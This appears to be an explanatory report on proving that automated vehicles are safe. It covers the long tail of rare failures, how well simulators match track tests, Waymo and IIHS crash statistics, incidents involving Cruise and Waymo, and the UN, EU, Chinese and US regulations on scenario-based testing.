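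Two hypothetical cars illustrate the argument. Each fails once per million miles. Car A has 10 kinds of failure, each occurring once per 10 million miles, while Car B has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Both drive 100 million miles, and their developers fix each kind of failure the first time it appears. Car A fails about 10 times and then hardly ever again. Car B fails about 100 times, and fixing those failures lowers its failure rate by only 0.1%.

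The premise about combinations is hard to dispute. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. For the pedestrian, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. For the worker, it must wait until the sign is turned. People, poles and stop signs are all common in training data. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* explains that such cases are numerous because the number of corners in a space grows exponentially with its dimensions, and that fixing one does nothing for the rest.

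The third premise, that rare situations together matter, is the weakest because Koopman expects a heavy tail but does not measure one. Developers could look for it in their own records. New kinds of failure become rarer as testing continues for Car A but keep appearing at almost the same rate for Car B. A larger fleet makes this difference easier to see. In *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, Squair (2018) reports Koopman's point that very rare events will become visible when a company increases its number of vehicles tenfold.

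Another objection is that a rare situation need not be a difficult one. A car that stops for anything large in its lane can handle a sofa, a ladder or a loose horse. One good rule, or one improvement in training, may therefore remove thousands of kinds of failure. This is probably the best reply to the argument, and much of the case for learned driving depends on it. Koopman answers that the right response often depends on context, as with the two stop signs, and that retraining does not always work. The essay cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

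Another objection is that losses have an upper limit. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* makes this objection about insurance, where a company cannot lose more than the total value it insures. The objection is weaker for driving, because Koopman's argument is about the number of different failures and would hold even if every crash were equally bad.

Defenders can also point to total crash rates, which count crashes even when nobody has listed their cause. Waymo's low injury rate over more than 200 million miles therefore already includes whatever rare events its cars met. A heavy tail is compatible with a low overall risk, but it limits how far developers can reduce the remaining risk by fixing failures one at a time. Koopman accepts that developers don't need to catch every rare case, only enough to make the remaining risk tolerable, but he thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible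 at all.

Robotaxi companies already rely on a partial remedy, in which the car requests help from a remote human assistant when it cannot interpret a situation. Koopman considers this necessary for general robotaxi service but lists four conditions for it to be safe. The car must detect that it needs help, the assistant must understand the scene, there must be enough time and control to act, and the assistant must rarely make mistakes. The first condition is the hardest to meet, because neural networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Companies also need enough assistants to handle a surge in requests, such as when a power cut affects many cars at once.

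## Checking simulated results against the road, since 2020

A vehicle can pass its simulated tests and still be unsafe for two reasons. The simulator may be inaccurate, so the real vehicle behaves differently in the same situation. Or every simulated test may be accurate, but the tests leave out situations that matter, so the vehicle still crashes too often. Engineers investigate the first problem by repeating simulated tests with a real vehicle, and the second by comparing test results with what happens in traffic.

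### Small errors in a simulated cut-in

A simulator can be wrong about what the sensors detect, how the vehicle moves or what other road users do. In the earlier cut-in with a closing speed of 10 m/s, an ego vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of 13.3 m. The table shows how the required gap changes if the real world differs slightly from the simulation.

| Difference on the real road | Gap needed |
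|---|---|
| None | 13.3 m |
| Software detects the other car 0.2 s later | 15.3 m |
| Wet surface limits braking to 5 m/s² | 15.0 m |
| Other car is 2 m/s slower | 18.0 m |
| All three | 22.8 m |

With a gap of 14 m, the car passes the test in the simulator, but any one of these differences would cause a crash on the road. Together they add 9.5 m, more than the 8.3 m sum of their separate effects, because the car covers more of the gap during a late reaction when the closing speed is higher. Engineers who check each part of a simulator separately can therefore underestimate its total error.

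Tyres and brakes are the easiest parts of a simulation to check, because a small change in grip causes a small change in stopping distance. Perception is harder to check because a slight difference in how the simulator renders a surface may change what a neural network detects, and nobody can say in advance which differences matter.

### A hesitating pedestrian, simulated and real

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues measured the combined effect of such errors by running the same tests in a simulator and on a track. They scanned part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and built a detailed virtual copy of it. In their scenario, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long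 the hesitation lasted.

The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of a scenario involving a car and a pedestrian. They classed a test as unsafe if the centres of the two came within 2.5 m of each other, which happened in 2% of the tests. They then picked seven tests to repeat with a real Lincoln running Baidu's Apollo software and a dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
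|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 tests) | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases (3 tests) | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe (2 tests) | 5 | 0 |

62.5% of the runs expected to be unsafe were unsafe, and 93.3% of those expected to be safe were safe. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are very wide, roughly 24% to 91% for the first figure and 68% to nearly 100% for the second.

The first figure is encouraging for engineers looking for faults, because a handful of simulated failures led them to real ones, including a collision, in a single day of track testing. The second figure matters more for a safety claim. If one in 15 of all the simulated passes were unsafe in reality, there would be about 85 unsafe cases among the passes and only about 16 among the simulated failures. The estimate of 85 is surely too high, because the researchers deliberately chose borderline passes for most of these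 runs. But when passes vastly outnumber failures, even a small error rate among the passes can account for most of the unsafe cases.

Individual runs also varied a lot. In one test, the minimum distance was 4.8 m in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m on the track, partly because a person with a countdown timer had to start the dummy by hand. To separate this variation in timing from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four track runs five times each, using the timings from the track.

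The Skorokhod metric measures the worst mismatch between two runs in position or timing. A path that is 1 m off at a single point, or 1 second late throughout, scores 1. By this metric, the car's real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11. Repeated simulations of the same run differed from one another by 1 to 4, because Apollo did not behave identically each time.

A small enough mismatch would let engineers transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the road. If the simulated and real paths never differed by more than 1 m, a simulated distance of 5 m would mean at least 4 m in reality. With a mismatch of 5 m or more, even the safest of the seven tests, where the simulated distance fell no lower than about 6 m, could not guarantee the required 2.5 m.

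The causes of the six unsafe runs were more encouraging for simulation. The software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second in only one of them, although that run ended in the collision. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first, a planning fault that does not depend on realistic images.

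Most later comparisons leave out some part of reality. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a small-scale model car with its virtual copy and found that only some test results carried over. Feng's track tests, described earlier, put a real car among virtual ones, which removes errors in vehicle dynamics but leaves the simulated perception of traffic unchecked. Sorokin et al. and NVIDIA compared one simulator with another, which would not reveal an error common to both.

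*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) proposes a systematic way to assign each test case to a test bench. For example, a cut-in that depends on tyre grip in the rain might need a test track, while a fault in the rules for giving way might show up in a very simple simulator.

### Qualifying a simulator under ISO/PAS 34506

On 7 October 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying the virtual test environments that developers use to evaluate automated driving systems. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. The draft scope covered open-loop and closed-loop tests, including tests of the actual driving software and of a mathematical model of it.

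The scheme considers a simulator's performance, development and use. For the cut-in, performance means how closely simulated braking and detection match measurements from a real car. Development includes where the tyre and sensor models came from and whether anyone checked the code. Use includes whether testers ran the right version and stayed within the speeds and weather for which they had evidence. All three matter because even an accurate simulator produces wrong results if someone loads a different car's tyre model.

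Measurements from real vehicles are still the basis for checking simulations. ASAM explains in its *Automotive Industry Insights* that engineers validate models by comparing simulated results with real experiments, and must repeatedly prove that a test environment is still suitable.

How accurate the simulator has to be depends on the test. An error of 2 m doesn't matter if the simulated car stops with 5 m to spare, but if it stops with only 1 m to spare, the real car might crash. A sensible tester would therefore accept a simulated pass only if its margin is larger than the simulator's known error, and would repeat the rest on a track.

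Even a well-run qualification leaves large gaps. Engineers cannot safely stage the worst crashes with real people, so they have the least evidence for the cases where accuracy matters most. For the rare scenes that world models generate, there may be no real recording to compare with.

A qualification also applies only to a particular combination of simulator and driving software. A new perception network might respond to a flaw in the simulated images that the old one ignored, even if the simulator hasn't changed.

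The number of paired tests also limits what a qualification can show. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of simulated passes would be unsafe on a track, engineers need to repeat about 300 of those passes on the track and find every run safe. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up their equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, 300 runs would take about 12 half-days, for one junction and one pedestrian. Showing an error rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs. A qualification can establish that a simulator is good enough to find common faults, but paired tests alone cannot support the very low failure rates in a claim about serious injuries.

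Finally, engineers can still run the wrong tests in a perfectly accurate simulator.

### Reconstructed crashes and the attentive driver

Waymo provides the best evidence on whether good test results lead to fewer crashes, because it has published simulations and has a long driving record. Its own researchers ran the simulations.

In 2021, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and simulated Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. When the software replaced the driver who had started the chain of events, for example by running a red light, it avoided every crash in simulation. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In most of the rest, someone hit the Waymo car from behind.

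The perfect score in the first group is unsurprising, since a working automated car does not get drunk or run red lights. The choice of crashes also favours the software, because every case in the sample is one where a person failed. A car could avoid all of these crashes and still crash in situations that people handle easily.

Waymo therefore also uses a harder standard called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict), a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the developing conflict. techyes' *Waymo pitted its autonomous vehicles against a virtual superhuman driver* explains that Waymo built the model because it considered a comparison with normal drivers insufficient.

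Waymo reported that its software avoided 75% of reconstructed crashes that someone else had started, while the model driver avoided 62.5%. The estimated risk of serious injury fell by 93% with the software and 84% with the model driver. The difference in crashes avoided is 12.5 percentage points, and a slightly different reaction time for the model driver could change it considerably. Waymo designed the software, the simulator and the model driver, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one by an outside laboratory.

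The attentive driver is still a useful standard for tests, but researchers cannot check it against traffic statistics. As Waymo points out, nobody records how many miles people drive attentively, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive driving.

### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. It compares the number of crashes its vehicles had, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

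The table gives the main results. The intervals are approximate, since they follow from rounded counts and treat the human rate as exact.

| Crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| – between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
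| – one vehicle only | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to over 99% |
| – with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| – with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| – front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

The pattern broadly agrees with the 2021 simulations. Single-vehicle crashes have almost disappeared, and the smallest reduction in the table is in front-to-rear crashes, which include the ones that Waymo's software could not prevent in the reconstructions. This is evidence that the simulations were informative, but not very strong evidence, because anyone could have guessed without them that a cautious robotaxi would rarely crash on its own and would still be hit from behind.

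A direct test would compare many versions of the software to see whether those with worse simulated results crashed more often on the road. Developers should never release a version that does badly in simulation, so data on such versions will always be scarce. More realistically, a company could publish its predicted rate for each type of crash before a release, and the actual rate afterwards. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues more generally that scenario-based testing still lacks an adequate statistical basis.

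Waymo uses its safety case to decide in advance whether a new version is safe enough. It uses the crash record only later, to check that process.

### The independent estimate

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, has made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study started with reports of 736 crashes of automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny scrapes, which human drivers rarely report. The researchers therefore read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the crashes.

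Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer (95% interval 60% to 75%) than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended 40% less often, but the interval for that figure just includes no difference.

The IIHS figures show an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, but the human benchmarks differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo expects 6.71 injury crashes per million miles from human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues count 1.27. Waymo multiplies its count by about 1.5 to include an estimated number of injuries that nobody reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area.

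Both choices are defensible, but they affect the result. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Compared with the IIHS figure, with the same allowance for unreported crashes, that would be a reduction of about 64% instead of 90%. This is only a rough check because the figures cover different periods. It suggests that the reduction is real but its exact size is uncertain.

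Injury figures also need careful reading because, as Teoh and colleagues point out, an empty car has nobody inside to hurt, which lowers the injury rate without any better driving. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty. Of the 31 crashes with an empty car, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 with somebody on board.

Other differences bias the comparison against Waymo. About 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, probably because it does more of its driving at night, when crash rates are higher. Nobody can correct for this properly, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that dividing crashes by miles is clearly better than counting them, but that the roads and operating conditions must match too.

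The human average is also open to dispute as a standard, because it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues write that beating it does not make an automated car "safe". The results apply only to Waymo, the one company whose published mileage allowed the researchers to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that reports to the regulator. Its results are consistent with the large reductions at junctions and in single-vehicle crashes, but this method cannot measure how often a company's cars crash.

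### What happens after a collision: Cruise in 2023

Individual incidents are also worth examining because statistics on common crashes reveal little about rare failures. Testing may have missed a failure because the scenario was not included, developers had dismissed it as rare, or the simulation produced the wrong result. Companies seldom publish the tests they ran before an incident, so determining which of these happened is partly guesswork.

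On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise stopped all driverless operation that month and recalled 950 vehicles. Cruise explained in its recall report that the software had mistaken the collision for the kind of side impact after which the car was meant to move out of traffic.

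A search for critical scenarios would probably have missed this fault. Most of the tests described so far end at the moment of contact because they check whether the car can avoid a collision. Here, the software made its worst decision after the collision. A tester could have found the fault by running the simulation for another ten seconds, provided the simulator could represent a person lying under a car and the resulting sensor readings, which few simulators were built to do.

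Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver, so the chance that they had already had such a collision was between 5% and 39%. Road driving was therefore unlikely to reveal the problem in time. Such collisions were still common enough to matter, since the United States has about one traffic death from all causes per 92 million miles driven.

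The case also showed that researchers who compare automated cars' crashes depend on companies to describe their own crashes fully. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the agency later fined the company $1.5 million.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo cars stopped in the road, some in junctions, and the company suspended its service.

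Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights. The company says its cars treat them as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car would sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the assistants fell behind, and the cars waited.

Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can handle 40 requests a minute, which is plenty on a normal day. If a power cut produces 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front.

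No test of a single car would show this. A scenario usually covers one ego vehicle for perhaps ten seconds, and the car could pass every such test. The risk formula has the same limitation, because it multiplies the average number of encounters per hour by the harm in each. It treats a thousand dark traffic signals the same whether they are spread over a year or occur in one evening, but only the second case overwhelms the assistants. A scenario covering the whole fleet, including the people who support it, was missing.

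### A child between queued cars in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and crossed the road quickly between that car and the one ahead, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph before it braked and hit her. She reported minor injuries.

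This is the same situation as the warehouse example, but on a street, and it is a standard test for automated cars. Waymo said that its car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the girl, and that an attentive driver, according to its model, would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the software reacted well, and the simulations had included this scenario without any obvious error.

But Waymo's comparison, like the Japanese carmakers' tests, leaves out anticipation, because it takes the approach speed as given. A car that brakes from 17 to 6 mph over a certain distance would stop over the same distance from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. Driving just over 1 mph slower past the queue might therefore have prevented the collision, and a careful driver outside a school at drop-off time may well go slower than that.

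### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo recalled the software in December but had already updated its cars by 17 November.

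Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* says that the recall did not fully fix the problem, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported a further case in Austin, Texas, on 25 March 2026. In November, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing as saying that "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update. Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March.

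The update may have reduced the weekly number of incidents even though most of them came after it. The recalled software entered service on 20 August 2025, about 13 weeks before the update was complete, and the rest of the school year was about twice as long. If the update had halved the weekly number, about half of the total would still have come afterwards, and a growing fleet would raise that share. Still, the later incidents show that Waymo considered the problem solved when it was not, so whatever tests it used to check the repair were inadequate.

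Stopped school buses are too common and too well known to have been left out of the test scenarios as unlikely. The car in September had clearly responded to the bus, but then moved off too early. The recall covered only software released from 20 August onwards, so an update may have introduced the fault or made it worse. Lee's differential stress testing, which compares each version with the one before it, is meant to catch such faults.

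The simulated buses may also have varied too little. A real bus can be on the far side of the road, partly behind a lorry or in low sun, and its lights start flashing before the arm comes out. The public records do not show which explanation is right, and NHTSA's new inquiry is meant to find the cause. Passing a bus without touching anyone does not count as a crash, so these incidents do not affect Waymo's injury figures, however dangerous they were.

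Human error contributed to a failure in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus ahead had its signals on. The NTSB found that the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. A simulation would have to include the assistant's answer to reveal the danger, because a test of the driving software alone could count the request for help as a correct response.

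## Scenario evidence in vehicle regulation, since 2021

Vehicle regulators traditionally publish a test, such as stopping from a given speed within a given distance, and approve any car that passes. No list of such tests can cover everything an automated driving system may meet. Since 2021, regulators have moved towards judging the evidence manufacturers collect themselves, including which scenarios they chose and why.

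### A model driver for cut-ins

The first step was *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without further commands from the driver. It originally applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h.

Its rule for cut-ins is a formula. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured when the other car's front wheel is 30 cm over the lane marking, is more than

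*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the closing speed in m/s. The rule applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m.

An annex also describes a competent and careful human driver, as guidance on which collisions are preventable. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk once the other car moves more than 37.5 cm from the middle of its lane, and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) over 0.6 seconds.

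At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the model driver needs a gap of about 21 m when the other car starts to stray. If that car then takes 0.72 seconds to get 30 cm over the line, the gap shrinks to 13.8 m, so the formula is about 2 m stricter than the model driver. The automated car in the earlier examples, which waits half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s², needs 13.3 m. It would do slightly better than the model driver but still fail the formula. To pass, it has to start reacting while the other car is drifting towards the line.

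A manufacturer can calculate in advance which crashes would count against such a system. But the annex covers only three events: a cut-in, a car ahead that brakes, and a car ahead that moves out and reveals a slower one. These may be enough for a motorway lane, but in a city regulators would need a model driver for every kind of encounter.

### The EU's scenario annex

The European Commission's 2022 regulation covers fully automated vehicles in three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two points, and valet parking. An annex lists scenarios and their parameters. The manufacturer must also submit its own selection of scenarios, describe its methods and tools, and provide evidence that its simulations are sound. Assessors then judge whether the selection addresses the relevant hazards, so passing the listed tests is not enough.

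The regulation sorts scenarios into nominal (ordinary, foreseeable traffic), critical, and failure scenarios (in which a component breaks). It left much open to interpretation, and the Commission's research centre published guidance in Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues' *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (2024). Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) followed with an addendum on approval tests and operational design domains.

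Until 2026, manufacturers could use this route only for small series of up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. In March 2026, the European Commission added requirements for valet parking so that it could lift the limit for valet parking first. A parking car must avoid every collision with anyone who cuts in, crosses or stands in its path, whereas the general rules exempt crashes that the vehicle could not have prevented.

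This rule is demanding. If a child steps out from between two parked cars 3 m ahead, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 13 km/h or less, but the regulation allows up to 30 km/h. The manufacturer therefore has to make the car slow down before anyone appears. The Japanese carmakers' tests leave out this kind of anticipation.

The tests are less strict than they look because the manufacturer specifies the test object. Testers place this "smallest relevant object" in eight kinds of position, such as behind a bend or near the top of a ramp, and check that the car stops. The object is defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Under a literal reading of this definition, a system that cannot detect a crawling toddler would be tested with a larger object. The approval authority sets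 the pass-fail criteria and can demand extra scenarios, so it can close this gap, provided it notices the problem.

### Five kinds of evidence

UN working groups had meanwhile developed a general approach, the New Assessment/Test Method, which Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS* dates to the years from 2021. It starts from a catalogue of scenarios and combines five kinds of evidence, usually called pillars. For the cut-in, they might work like this:

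- In simulation, engineers run thousands of combinations of gap and closing speed.
- On a track, they repeat a few of these with a real car and a soft target, partly to check the simulator.
- On public roads, they observe how the car copes with cut-ins that nobody staged.
- In an audit, assessors examine how the company chose the gaps, who checked the tyre model and what happens after a failed test.
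- After the car goes on sale, the company monitors its performance and reports dangerous events.

The kinds of evidence compensate for one another's weaknesses. Simulation costs little but may be inaccurate, while track tests are physical but few. They can still miss the same scenario. If nobody at the company has thought of a car towing a boat, neither the simulations nor the track tests will include one, and the auditor may find the process orderly despite the omission. Only driving in traffic, before or after approval, is likely to reveal the problem. The French transport ministry's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (DGITM, 2024) therefore treats experience in service as a source of new scenarios.

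### The status of the two UN texts

The UN has written this method into two texts with the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is for countries that write the requirements into their own law, including those where manufacturers certify their own cars, such as the United States.

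GTR 26 and Regulation No. 185 differ in legal status. On 24 June 2026, 12 parties, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, established GTR 26 by consensus, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GTR 26 has no direct force until a country adopts it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* records that a separate committee adopted Regulation No. 185 at the same session, but adoption did not make it law either.

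The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft regulation on 30 July, which opened a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) estimated that this would take about a month, which was too short.

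### What manufacturers must show

Japan's representative told the UN forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass-fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This is the main change from Regulation No. 157. A manufacturer now has to argue that its car is safe enough in cut-ins of every kind, rather than avoid a cut-in at 11.8 m because a formula requires it. An assessor then has to decide whether the argument is sound.

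Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the passages on scenarios. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading, but the quotations are specific. The manufacturer must describe how it identifies and generates scenarios, using recorded data, expert knowledge and random variation. The result must include three kinds of situation:

| Situation | Meaning | Example with a cut-in |
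|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Normal driving, nothing critical or broken | A car moves in 40 m ahead at the same speed |
| Critical | Somebody must act promptly to avoid or soften a crash | A car moves in 15 m ahead, 36 km/h slower |
| Failure | A fault compromises the system's ability to drive | A car moves in just after the front radar fails |

The EU's 2022 definition of a critical scenario differs from the UN's by emphasising unexpected conditions with an "exceptionally low probability" and weaknesses of the system. A hard cut-in that happens every rush hour is clearly critical under the UN wording but fits the EU wording less easily. A manufacturer that labelled its tests for one regulation could not simply reuse those labels for the other.

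The manufacturer must then explain how its selection gives "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and state the method, metrics and targets it used. The quoted passages contain no minimum percentage. This leaves manufacturers much freedom in how they measure coverage. The coverage of Schallau and colleagues' recordings, for example, was 100% or 26% depending on how many features they counted.

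A European Commission proposal for the official guidance is meant to limit this freedom. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), assessors can consider coverage of the operating environment, the system's driving skills, the types of scenario and the rules of the road, but no single one is enough. A company could not then rely on a high coverage figure for road layouts alone, though it could still omit trailers from all four lists.

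Assessors also judge coverage across simulation, track and road tests together. Suppose a manufacturer divides its cut-ins into 110 blocks. It simulates 100 of them and tests 12 on a track, including 8 of the simulated ones. Combined coverage is 104 out of 110, or 95%. An assessor who looked only at this figure would miss how heavily it depends on the simulator, because track tests have checked only 8% of the simulated blocks.

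The texts separately require manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible. ISO/PAS 34506 could be used to organise that evidence. Under the draft GTR, authorities could also demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary. Draft guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lets assessors choose confirmatory scenarios inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. These tests are probably the best protection against manufacturers tuning cars to their own scenarios, but the assessor has to know enough to choose difficult ones.

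The safety case combines all the evidence and must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk. According to Foretellix, assessors should consider the safety case robust only if the tests reasonably cover foreseeable conditions and events, including those beyond the system's limits. The company also claims that miles driven do not count as evidence, but none of the passages it quotes supports this, and road testing is an accepted source of evidence. A more accurate reading is that mileage alone is not enough.

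### Unsettled parts of the UN rules

The forum has postponed several difficult questions. A British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs in October 2026 identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment, and vice versa. In another paper, Japan proposed working out whether end-to-end systems need their own rules, because their decisions are hard to explain or reproduce after an accident. A working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

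The definition of a road user is not settled. In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision. The rules list animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, so manufacturers must already account for animals such as deer in the road.

The forum may adopt the guidance document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). If nobody blocks the regulation, the first applications could therefore arrive before authorities have agreed on how to interpret it. This is a risk for countries that recognise one another's approvals, because a car approved by the most lenient authority could be sold in all of them.

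### China and the United States

China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on the day the UN sent its notification. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it covers Level 3 systems, which can prompt a user to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a user to take over. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

China's representative told the UN that the country's national rules build on the draft GTR but are more detailed. They include standardized test scenarios, which let authorities compare cars directly and prevent a company from leaving out an event it finds difficult. But manufacturers know these tests in advance. Using both fixed scenarios and the manufacturer's own evidence seems sensible, because the fixed scenarios can catch obvious omissions while the manufacturer's safety case addresses the particular car.

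The United States voted for the GTR but has not made it binding on manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party should start the process of adopting all or part of the GTR, or explain in writing why it cannot. In July, NHTSA asked for comments on updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing. It will accept comments until at least July 2027.

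Older law is another problem in the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a project to work out how 81 existing safety standards apply to new designs, particularly automated ones. This work may allow a car without a steering wheel onto the market, but it does not test how well the car drives. American regulators rely much more on finding defects after release. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew its incident reporting requirements in a form it describes as less burdensome and more focused on safety-critical information.

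### Mobile robots under EU machinery law

Both UN texts apply only to road vehicles, so neither covers the warehouse robot. In the EU, the robot falls under the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006.

The regulation has specific requirements for autonomous mobile machinery. The machine must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or detect nearby people, domestic animals and obstacles that could create a risk. A supervisor must be able to stop it remotely. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise later if the machine's behaviour evolves in the ways it was designed to. An outside body must assess any safety function that depends on self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, but this requirement does not cover a conventional scanner that triggers the brakes.

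The manufacturer must therefore treat the person hidden by the shelving as a hazard, much as under ISO 12100, but does not have to publish a catalogue of scenarios, state a coverage target or report near misses to a regulator as a carmaker would. The lighter duty is defensible for a slow robot in a building with trained staff, but harder to defend for a delivery robot on a pavement, where the owner doesn't control the surroundings or the people in them.

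### Three standards for "safe enough"

The regulations use similar phrases that can lead to different decisions. "No unreasonable risk" is the most common phrase and the least informative until it is defined. The EU's comparison with manual driving brings its criterion close to a positive risk balance. France uses a related principle, GAME ("generally at least equivalent"), which DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2023) links to scenario-based work.

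Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the UN texts also require the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Suppose average drivers have 40 injury crashes per 10 million miles on certain roads, and careful drivers would have 25. Car A has 30, so it has a positive risk balance compared with average drivers but does worse than careful ones. Car B has 15, fewer than either group, but it fails a rule against any foreseeable and preventable collision because a careful driver would easily have avoided 3 of them.

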